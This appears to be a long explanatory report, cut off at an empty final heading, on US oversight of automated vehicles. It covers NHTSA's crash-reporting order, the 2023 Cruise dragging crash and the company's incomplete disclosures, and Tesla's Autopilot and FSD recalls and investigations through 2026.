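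NHTSA estimates that complying with the order takes 19,208 hours of work a year across all companies, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It assumes that each report takes two hours, one of them an engineer's, and estimates the total cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that filing is the smaller part of the work, because a company has to check every crash it hears about to find the few that must be reported. According to the Alliance, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims and notices a year under the early warning rules between 2018 and 2022.

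That criticism is fair, but it probably changes the estimate little. If each of those 18,000 cases took 15 minutes to screen, the total would rise by 4,500 hours, or less than a quarter. The real figure could be higher, since the order defines notice more broadly than the early warning rules do, and ambiguous cases need checking more than once. It would still be a modest burden for an industry that sells about 16 million vehicles a year in the United States.

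The association made a stronger point when it complained that nobody had tried to work out whether the safety gains justify the reporting burden. NHTSA replied in general terms that Level 2 reports had informed "numerous" investigations, but it did not name any in its notice.

### What NHTSA does with the reports

A report does not by itself restrict a car or start a recall. NHTSA first reviews the reports to decide which ones to examine more closely. It expects to review more than 9,000 reports a year, spending about 15 minutes on three-quarters of them and two hours on each of the others. That adds up to 6,582 hours a year, or the work of about three full-time employees.

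The September 2025 version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* says that, after a crash report, investigators may inspect the vehicle or the crash site, demand more information from the company, open a defect investigation, or request a recall. At that stage they can also ask for mileage, which the order does not require companies to report. NHTSA therefore treats the order as an early warning system and has no plans to use it to rate companies' safety.

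The investigation NHTSA opened in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, shows the order working as intended. Investigators identified four SGO reports in which a Tesla had crashed after driving into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Any one report would have revealed little, but together they raised the question of whether the system could recognise conditions in which it should not be operating.

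A year earlier, NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's robotaxis behaved around pedestrians. It learned of two of the incidents from the company's own reports and two from videos posted online. The investigation into how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses began with a media report.

The school bus case came from outside the reporting system because the order covers only crashes. Passing a stopped school bus is illegal and dangerous, but the order does not require the company to report it if the car touches nothing and causes no one else to crash. The same applies to a car that runs a red light, drives through a closed freeway lane or blocks a fire engine. The closed-lane incidents that led Waymo to leave the freeways in May 2026 would not, by themselves, have required an SGO report.

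NHTSA can still act on such events. The duty to report safety defects does not depend on a crash, and investigators can use complaints and press coverage. Claims Journal reported that in July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, and that he planned to meet with developers. But nobody has to give the agency a regular count of these events, so it cannot easily tell whether they are becoming more or less common. Some commenters on the renewal proposed adding near misses, but NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies.

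California's new reports fill a small part of this gap by covering immobilised cars and hard braking. Federal policy could end them, though. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants a national system that forbids separate state and local reporting, and NHTSA has said it wants to replace the "patchwork" of state rules. If the federal government overrode California's reporting rules without adding non-crash events to its own system, regulators would know less than they do today.

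### The renewal and the planned rule

The order's term is three years from its issue on 24 April 2025. But a federal agency also needs OMB's approval to collect information from the public, and OMB had approved the order's reporting requirements for three years in March 2023. NHTSA first asked for an "extension" of that approval on 4 March 2026. In its second notice, on 26 May, it asked for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had expired in between. A lapse would matter because no one has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number.

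NHTSA received 14 comments on the first notice, most of which supported keeping the order but with various changes. It rejected all the changes for now. The public could send further comments to OMB until late June.

While the order was still due to expire in April 2026, NHTSA announced that it would propose a rule to make the order permanent. The law firm Honigman quoted the agency as considering a wider range of reportable incidents, along with "reporting of deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled". Another firm, Sidley, noted that the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed a rule that would largely codify the order. In May 2026, NHTSA was still "planning" the rule and discussed only what might follow if it published a proposal.

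Mileage reporting also looks less likely than it did when NHTSA announced the plan. IIHS asked for standardised monthly mileage by location, so that San Francisco and suburban Phoenix, for example, could have separate crash rates. NHTSA refused to add mileage to the order because it said this would change the programme's focus and increase the burden. It could still require mileage in the future rule, but the same objection would apply. For now, the monthly mileage that California collects could supply the missing figure, but only for crashes in that state.

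NHTSA is preparing behavioural standards for automated cars as a separate project. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency would first ask for comments on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and hoped to finish before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal. Such tests could address illegal manoeuvres before a car goes into service, but they would not measure how often the manoeuvres happen afterwards.

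Carmakers would prefer the American order to look more like the United Nations rules that apply in Europe. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, includes in-service monitoring. As the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes it, a manufacturer must notify the authority that approved the vehicle type "as soon as practical" after learning of any safety-critical occurrence. This applies if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. That authority approves vehicles before they go on the market, whereas NHTSA approves no car in advance and has to look for defects afterwards.

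The shorter window would exclude some crashes that have little to do with the system. It would also exclude crashes in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact and was still working out what the car was doing. NHTSA kept the 30-second window for that reason, and because a change would make new reports harder to compare with old ones, but it will reconsider the window as it drafts the rule. The UN approach would not solve the problem that Ford's two crashes exposed either, because a manufacturer also reports only what it becomes aware of under Regulation No. 171.

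## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed General Motors' Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. By 18 August, Cruise had agreed to halve its fleet, and on 24 October the DMV suspended its driverless permits.

### Paid rides at all hours

Cruise had charged fares for driverless rides since June 2022, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and only in part of the city. In December 2022, it asked the CPUC to lift both restrictions. The request affected only paid rides, because Cruise could already carry passengers without a driver throughout San Francisco at any time if it didn't charge them (CPUC, 2023).

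Charging fares gave Cruise a reason to put many more cars on the same streets. In July 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told investors that San Francisco had room for several thousand cars, perhaps ten times Cruise's fleet at the time. City officials wanted the CPUC to keep paid driverless rides out of downtown and rush hour, and to let the fleet grow only in steps.

Their best evidence came from the fire department. By 8 August, its staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work, according to Mission Local (2023), which published them. The reports covered Waymo as well as Cruise, and most dated from that spring and summer. Four of them give an idea of the range:

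- On 24 January, a Cruise car stopped on a fire hose, between firefighters and their engine. It took several minutes to reach an operator through the car's intercom, and several more to move the car.
- On 21 March, during a windstorm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and caught fallen overhead wires on their roofs. They carried on uphill until the tension in the wire stopped them.
- On 7 June, a driverless car blocked a fire engine inside its station for more than eight minutes.
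- On 14 July, a Cruise car blocked both places where a ladder truck could have set up outside a burning apartment building.

In its later application for a rehearing, San Francisco (2023) explained that a car can do harm just by touching a hose, because a wheel can pull in an empty hose and sweep firefighters off their feet, and a full hose can burst and cut off the water.

The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds on its streets between June 2022 and June 2023, and suspected there were many more. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues told the commissioners on 7 August that the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly (*CPUC Status Conference*, 2023). At that hearing, Cruise disclosed that it had sent staff to retrieve a car 177 times, taking 14 minutes on average. This count excluded cars it had moved remotely. Jeanine Nicholson, the fire chief,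 pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

The CPUC approved the request three days later in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). It agreed that the incidents were hazardous but held that its rules gave it no grounds to refuse. An applicant needed a DMV permit and a complete, reasonable plan for protecting passengers, and Cruise had both. The rules set no minimum for past performance. The DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely, so the CPUC would not narrow the DMV-approved ODD or cap the fleet.

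The CPUC also found the evidence too weak, calling the city's reports "anecdotes" that did not amount to "a sufficiently robust set of facts". That passage responded to written comments from the spring, when the city could cite only 18 fire department reports. The final text does not mention the 55 reports.

It had stronger grounds for rejecting the city's estimate that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers do. The estimate was based on four crashes in about 790,000 miles. If crashes happen at random, four in that distance are consistent with a true rate between 1.4 and 13 per million miles. In three of the four, someone else had rear-ended the Cruise car.

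But the CPUC's objection to the fire reports was partly circular. It did not require companies to report unplanned stops, and the companies did not volunteer the figures, which left only witnesses on the street to count them. The CPUC then discounted their count because it was not systematic, but promised to develop better reporting rules. Commissioner John Reynolds, who according to Mission Local had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021, conceded on the day of the decision that "we do not yet have the data" to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The lack of data would have been a reasonable argument for expanding in steps, as the city had asked.

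### The halved fleet

On the evening of 17 August, a week after the decision, a Cruise robotaxi failed to yield to a fire engine with its lights and sirens on. The two collided, and the robotaxi's passenger was injured. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

KQED reported that the DMV asked Cruise to cut its robotaxi fleet by half and that Cruise agreed. Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023) called this an order, but KQED's account fits the DMV's limited powers at the time. The cap was to last until the DMV finished investigating and Cruise took "appropriate corrective actions".

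The cap reduced exposure, but each of Cruise's remaining cars could still use the same streets at the same speeds.

Cruise also changed its software so that its cars slowed down when they detected a siren and better predicted what emergency vehicles would do, according to Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023). The city's emergency department began sending both robotaxi companies electronic notices of active fires that specified how far away to stay. On 24 October, SFCTA (2023), the county transportation authority, told its board that it was too early to know whether the companies' changes were working. The DMV suspended Cruise that same day, before anyone could determine whether Cruise's changes worked.

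### The crash of 2 October

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just pulled away from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the next few seconds in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

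| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and from then on identifies her only intermittently. |
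| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault. Quinn Emanuel stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan, which is true but doesn't settle how well the robotaxi reacted. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. No human could be expected to react that fast, but fast reactions are one of the main selling points of automated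 driving.

Koopman also criticized the robotaxi's behavior before the crash. It sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Its software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that pointed to a collision, but did not account for that possibility.

After a crash, the robotaxi's software had to work out what kind of impact had occurred from the objects it had been tracking just before. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid much of her from its laser sensors, and the software wrongly concluded that the car had been in a side impact. Cruise's design called for the car to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. The robotaxi set off again a twentieth of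 a second after it had stopped.

The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. It cut the manoeuvre short only because a wheel was spinning against the resistance of her body, and it treated the spinning as a fault in the car. Otherwise the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved.

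A car that waits after a collision blocks the road, and Cruise had been criticized for months for blocking roads. Koopman suspects that this criticism helped shape the design. His guess is plausible, and if it is right, complaints about blocked roads made another kind of incident more dangerous. Clearing the lane after a minor bump makes sense only if the car can distinguish a minor bump from a collision that leaves a person underneath it.

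The useful restriction would have been on what a car may do after a collision. A narrower operational design domain (ODD) would not have helped much, because the crash happened on a city street with a 25 mph limit and neither investigation blamed the weather or the light.

### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted an internal message explaining that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By 6:28 a.m., staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise's first meeting with officials that day, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

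Cruise planned to play the full video and answer questions, an approach several employees described as letting the video speak for itself. It didn't plan to bring up the dragging unprompted.

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Full video, interrupted; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | No |
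| California DMV | Disputed | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, without problems | Yes |
| Journalists | A 21-second clip ending around the robotaxi's impact | No |

Employees also told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise had offered to show the CPUC the video and that the CPUC had declined. The CPUC later accused Cruise of withholding the full details.

At the NHTSA meeting, the video kept freezing, and the Cruise manager showing it paused at the first impact to take questions and never resumed it. In their notes for the meeting, Cruise's staff had called the dragging the "biggest issue". At 1:40 p.m. they sent NHTSA the complete video. Less than an hour later, a paralegal filed the written crash report required by the federal reporting order, and it left out the dragging. A follow-up report about a week later repeated that account and said there was nothing new. Cruise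 did not report that the car had pulled the woman forward until its third report, in early November, after GM had urged it to.

The DMV had even less information. Its crash form with a written narrative applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was in commercial service, so Cruise concluded that it did not have to file one. On 3 October, the DMV therefore knew about the crash only from a voicemail, an email that left out the dragging, and a meeting with a shared screen. The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for an appointment, made before the crash, to discuss expanding the fleet in San Francisco.

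The two sides still disagree about what appeared on that screen. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the second movement from another government agency. The department received the complete video on 13 October. All but one of the Cruise employees asked by the law firm Quinn Emanuel said they had played the full version, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The firm thought Cruise had probably played the full video and that a poor connection had probably kept the officials from seeing the dragging.

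It added, rightly, that the argument hardly matters, because nobody from Cruise told the DMV in words that the car had dragged a person. Some employees were relieved. One interviewee recalled that a colleague who had attended the meeting said something like "we dodged a bullet".

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead its regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. That finding needs some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation never established exactly what the remote staff had seen.

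Cruise was even less forthcoming with the press. On 3 October, its staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, hours after senior managers knew that it had then moved again. The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided that the fleet's overall record did not justify grounding it, and the cars kept driving for three more weeks.

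On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that a suspension has no set length. The CPUC's permission for paid rides lapsed automatically with the DMV permit. Two days later, Cruise also stopped operating its driverless cars in other states.

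In early November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the part that detects collisions could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The new software was meant to keep the car still in such cases.

Cruise estimated that without the update, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5% and 39%, so the estimate is believable, though a single crash cannot confirm it. The estimate also shows what was at stake in the August decision, because a fleet of 3,000 cars with the same defect, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have had between 1.5 and 15 such crashes a year.

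The penalties were all for what Cruise had reported, or failed to report:

- **CPUC.** Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle, in a case that could have brought a fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). It ended up paying $112,500 in 2024.
- **NHTSA.** In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. For at least two years it also had to tell the agency how many vehicles it was running and how far they drove, which the general reporting order does not require.
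- **Justice Department.** In November 2024, Cruise admitted to having submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid $500,000 under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

That admission is hard to square with Quinn Emanuel's finding that nobody had been shown to have misled regulators on purpose.

By then, Vogt had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). In spring 2024, Cruise returned to the road in Phoenix, first with human drivers and then with the system driving under a safety driver's supervision. It added Dallas and Houston, and in September announced a similar return to two cities in Silicon Valley. It never reopened its driverless service to the public. On 10 December 2024, GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on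 the robotaxi business, stopped funding it and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for private cars.

There is therefore no useful evidence on whether the recall would prevent a recurrence, because the cars running the new software had someone at the wheel who could keep them stopped after a collision.

### The crash or the reporting

Koopman wrote that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason the company had to shut down its operations. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". In January 2024, Cruise also cited the disclosure failure when it explained the suspension.

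Cruise had an interest in that explanation. A company can fix bad communication by replacing its managers, but doubts about whether its cars can recognise a person underneath them call the product itself into question. Quinn Emanuel was asked to review Cruise's dealings with regulators, not the safety of its cars, so it was likely to find the cause in those dealings. Koopman had no such interest, but he relied on the same documents and advised readers to assume that the documents showed Cruise in the best possible light.

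There is good evidence that Cruise could have lost its permits over the crash alone. The DMV listed unsafe vehicles as a separate ground, and Pony.ai had already lost its permit over a much milder crash. NHTSA had the full video within a day, and on 16 October it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.

The reporting failure better explains why the suspension lasted. Cruise had new software within weeks but still had no driverless service in California 13 months later. Before lifting the suspension, the DMV had to be satisfied that Cruise had corrected the problems, and it would have depended largely on Cruise's own data and explanations to judge that.

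When GM ended Cruise's robotaxi business, it cited the time and money needed to build the business up and growing competition. The suspension had made both problems worse, since Cruise earned no fares from driverless rides in 2024 while Waymo kept expanding.

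## Tesla's driver assistance recalls

California stopped Cruise's driverless cars by suspending permits. A driver assistance system in a private car needs no such permit, and the owner decides where to switch it on. Tesla sells two of these Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), and recalled both in 2023. As far as public records show, neither the recalls nor the federal investigations that followed had barred either system from any type of road, weather or speed range by December 2026.

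### The recommendation after Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was traveling on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. A truck turned across the highway, and the Tesla hit its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can only recommend changes. In its September 2017 report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. According to Goldin, in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, it also found that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways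 that contradicted Tesla's guidance. The board concluded that the risk of misuse would remain unless such systems automatically restricted themselves to suitable conditions.

The NTSB asked carmakers to build in safeguards that would limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. In a separate recommendation, it asked for better ways to sense whether the driver is paying attention. A later NTSB document lists Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo among the recipients.

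After the crash, Tesla tried to keep drivers attentive by shortening the time they could go without touching the wheel before a warning appeared, and by making that timing depend partly on the road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. But Autopilot still worked on highways with cross traffic. Tesla later told the board that design limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides which conditions are acceptable. Tesla's account of who is responsible is fair, but the board was worried that some drivers would misjudge those conditions.

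NHTSA could have pressed for a block, but it had closed its own investigation of Autopilot in January 2017. It had found no defect trend, and noted that drivers who ignored the warnings now lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive. Tesla's chronology of the later recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, begins on 13 August 2021, when NHTSA opened its next defect investigation of the system.

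### The crashes behind the Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened the new investigation after Teslas drove into emergency vehicles at the roadside. By June 2022, it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs that injured 15 people and killed one. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency was extending the investigation to 830,000 cars, almost every Tesla sold in the United States since the 2014 model year.

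NHTSA staff eventually reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on. They set aside 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for.
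- In 145, the car left the road after losing its grip, for instance in the wet.
- In 111, the driver had switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently without realising it, and the car drifted off the road.

The frontal crashes were the deadliest, with 14 deaths in 13 crashes. Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The results are in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

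| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 60 mph, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds, so the driver had plenty of time to react in more than half of these crashes. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

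These percentages cover only crashes. Drivers who looked up in time and braked are not in the data, so the percentages don't measure how often Autopilot users stop watching the road. They do show that Tesla's attention check was weak, because these drivers satisfied it and still crashed.

NHTSA's evidence on unsuitable roads is more limited. Its clearest example is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. The crash was nearly identical to the one in Williston seven years earlier. The agency also noted that drivers had used Autopilot on slippery roads against Tesla's recommendations. But neither document breaks the crashes down by type of road, so it is unclear from them how many a motorway-only rule would have prevented. Such a rule would have done little to prevent the wet-road crashes,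 since motorways also get wet.

NHTSA also tested rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that works almost anywhere. When a driver corrected the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched itself off, whereas the rival systems paused and came back on their own. Having to overcome that resistance and then reactivate the system discourages drivers from steering. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

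### Warnings instead of a block

NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to a recall on 5 December, according to Digital Dealer, and filed it a week later for about two million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the recall's update alongside the problems they were meant to solve.

| Problem | Change |
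|---|---|
| Drivers don't know which functions are on | An optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the lever and turns all of it off if the driver overrides the steering |
| Autopilot can be used off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as lights |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as they turn it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop watching later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
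| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

The second row is the closest the recall came to the NTSB's recommendation. Tesla and NHTSA had identified use off the highway as a problem, but the remedy was to check more often that the driver was paying attention there, and Autopilot could still be switched on in town.

To block use on unsuitable roads, the car compares its position with a map and doesn't let the system start if the road is not on the approved list. The block works even if the driver is tired, careless or has misunderstood the manual, and it reduces the miles driven with the system on those roads to zero.

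A warning is meant to make each mile driven with driver assistance safer without reducing the number of miles. It works only if the car detects that the driver has stopped watching, the driver responds, and there is still time to act. Any of these conditions can fail. In the frontal crashes NHTSA examined, the drivers had passed the attention check, most reacted late or not at all, and in eight cases the hazard had been visible for less than two seconds.

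The one-week suspension stops an individual driver from using Autopilot but does not change which roads it can be used on. A driver who keeps passing the checks can still use it on any street where it will engage.

Blocking has drawbacks. Maps go out of date, so driver assistance may be unavailable on a suitable road, or may switch off just as the driver enters a difficult junction. A map of approved roads also doesn't account for rain, and drivers can be just as inattentive on an approved road. Ford's BlueCruise offers hands-free driving only on mapped highways, and both of its fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, happened on interstates. The NTSB had good reason to ask for both limits on use and better monitoring, but the 2023 recall addressed only the monitoring.

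### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental steering overrides. All three types of crash had therefore recurred, although NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records no injuries among the 20.

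In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. It also found that a driver could turn the one-pull setting on or off while driving. On cars already on the road, that setting was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu. Tesla had meanwhile adjusted the sensitivity of the new monitoring and issued separate updates to address hydroplaning and crashes in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall did not include these changes.

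The crash count is harder to interpret. A preliminary search found 20 crashes in a little over four months, or fewer than five a month. In the year to August 2023, companies' crash reports to NHTSA had included 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 18 a month. The later rate is roughly three-quarters lower, but it is weak evidence against critics who regard the recall as a failure. The search covered only cars that had installed the update and probably missed crashes that Tesla had yet to report. Nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles those cars had driven with Autopilot on.

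NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. With those figures, it could calculate whether crashes per mile had fallen. No such calculation is public, and there is no sign that NHTSA had closed the query by December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

### Full Self-Driving and traffic law

FSD does far more than Autopilot. It makes turns, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, and Tesla intends it for city streets as well as highways. The driver must still supervise all of it.

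In February 2023, Tesla recalled FSD in more than 360,000 cars. The software could exceed speed limits or go through intersections "in an unlawful or unpredictable manner", according to the notice reproduced by vindecoder.site. For example, it could roll past stop signs or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. Tesla released a software update that changed how the system drove at intersections but still let drivers use it there.

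Some of the same behaviour was reported again two and a half years later. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into an intersection against a red light. Other cars turned into oncoming lanes, and 11 reports described cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane meant for going straight. NHTSA has not established whether the 2023 fix failed or newer software reintroduced the fault.

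Several of these reports raise doubts about driver supervision as a safeguard. At least some of the cars stopped completely at a red light, then set off while it was still red. A driver who has watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect that, and may have a second or less to react. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD can act so suddenly that even an attentive driver cannot prevent the violation. If so, better attention checks would not help much, and the remaining options would be to fix the software or keep it away from such intersections.

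Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had "taken action to address the issue" there. NHTSA did not say whether Tesla had corrected a map, changed the software or done something else. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla also issued an FSD update in the week the investigation opened.

NHTSA had received 62 complaints by 3 December 2025, up from 44 in October, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Some of the increase probably came from publicity. The agency's eight-month target for this kind of investigation passed in June 2026. No recall is known to have been issued by December, and FSD remained available at intersections.

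### Glare, fog and dust

The other main FSD investigation concerns weather and light. It began in October 2024 with four of Tesla's crash reports. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more incidents.

Tesla dropped radar in favour of cameras alone from mid-2021, and added software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, that software either missed the glare, fog or dust or warned the driver only just before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

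NHTSA suspects there were more than the nine crashes identified among 3.2 million vehicles, because Tesla told it that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla's report of it is dated seven months later. Tesla began working on better detection the day after it filed that report. Tesla concluded that the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Electrek reported in March 2026 that NHTSA was also running a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

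NHTSA has changed its definition of the suspected defect, which could affect the remedy. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. The 2026 document describes it as a failure by the system to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver. Tesla could fix the defect as now defined with an earlier, louder warning, without preventing FSD from driving into fog.

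A real limit on weather would be harder to build than a limit on roads. A car can look up a road on a map, but it has to detect fog itself, and NHTSA suspects that FSD does this badly. A robotaxi company can restrict its fleet centrally, as Waymo did for flooded roads. Tesla could in principle do the same with its customers' cars, since it already updates them remotely, but it would be switching off a feature that people had paid for.

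Tesla's publicity has moved in the opposite direction. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to the company on 2 July 2026, quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Another post, from the company's account, claimed that FSD could drive in whiteouts. The agency asked whether such statements were accurate. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla had changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert is an odd choice for a system that relies on the driver to step in, though Tesla may have had a defensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alert that goes off too often.

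Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Under NHTSA's usual 18-month target, the engineering analysis would run until September 2027. Tesla has not announced a weather restriction, and NHTSA has not ordered one.

More fatal crashes came to light in 2026. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, 82. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's own data confirmed driver assistance was on. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three others in November. Because Tesla withholds its crash narratives, outsiders can say little about what the systems did in the last seconds before impact.

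In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging, based on three videos, that Tesla's driverless robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes and no change to where or how the roughly 1,000 vehicles operate.

### Tesla's safety argument

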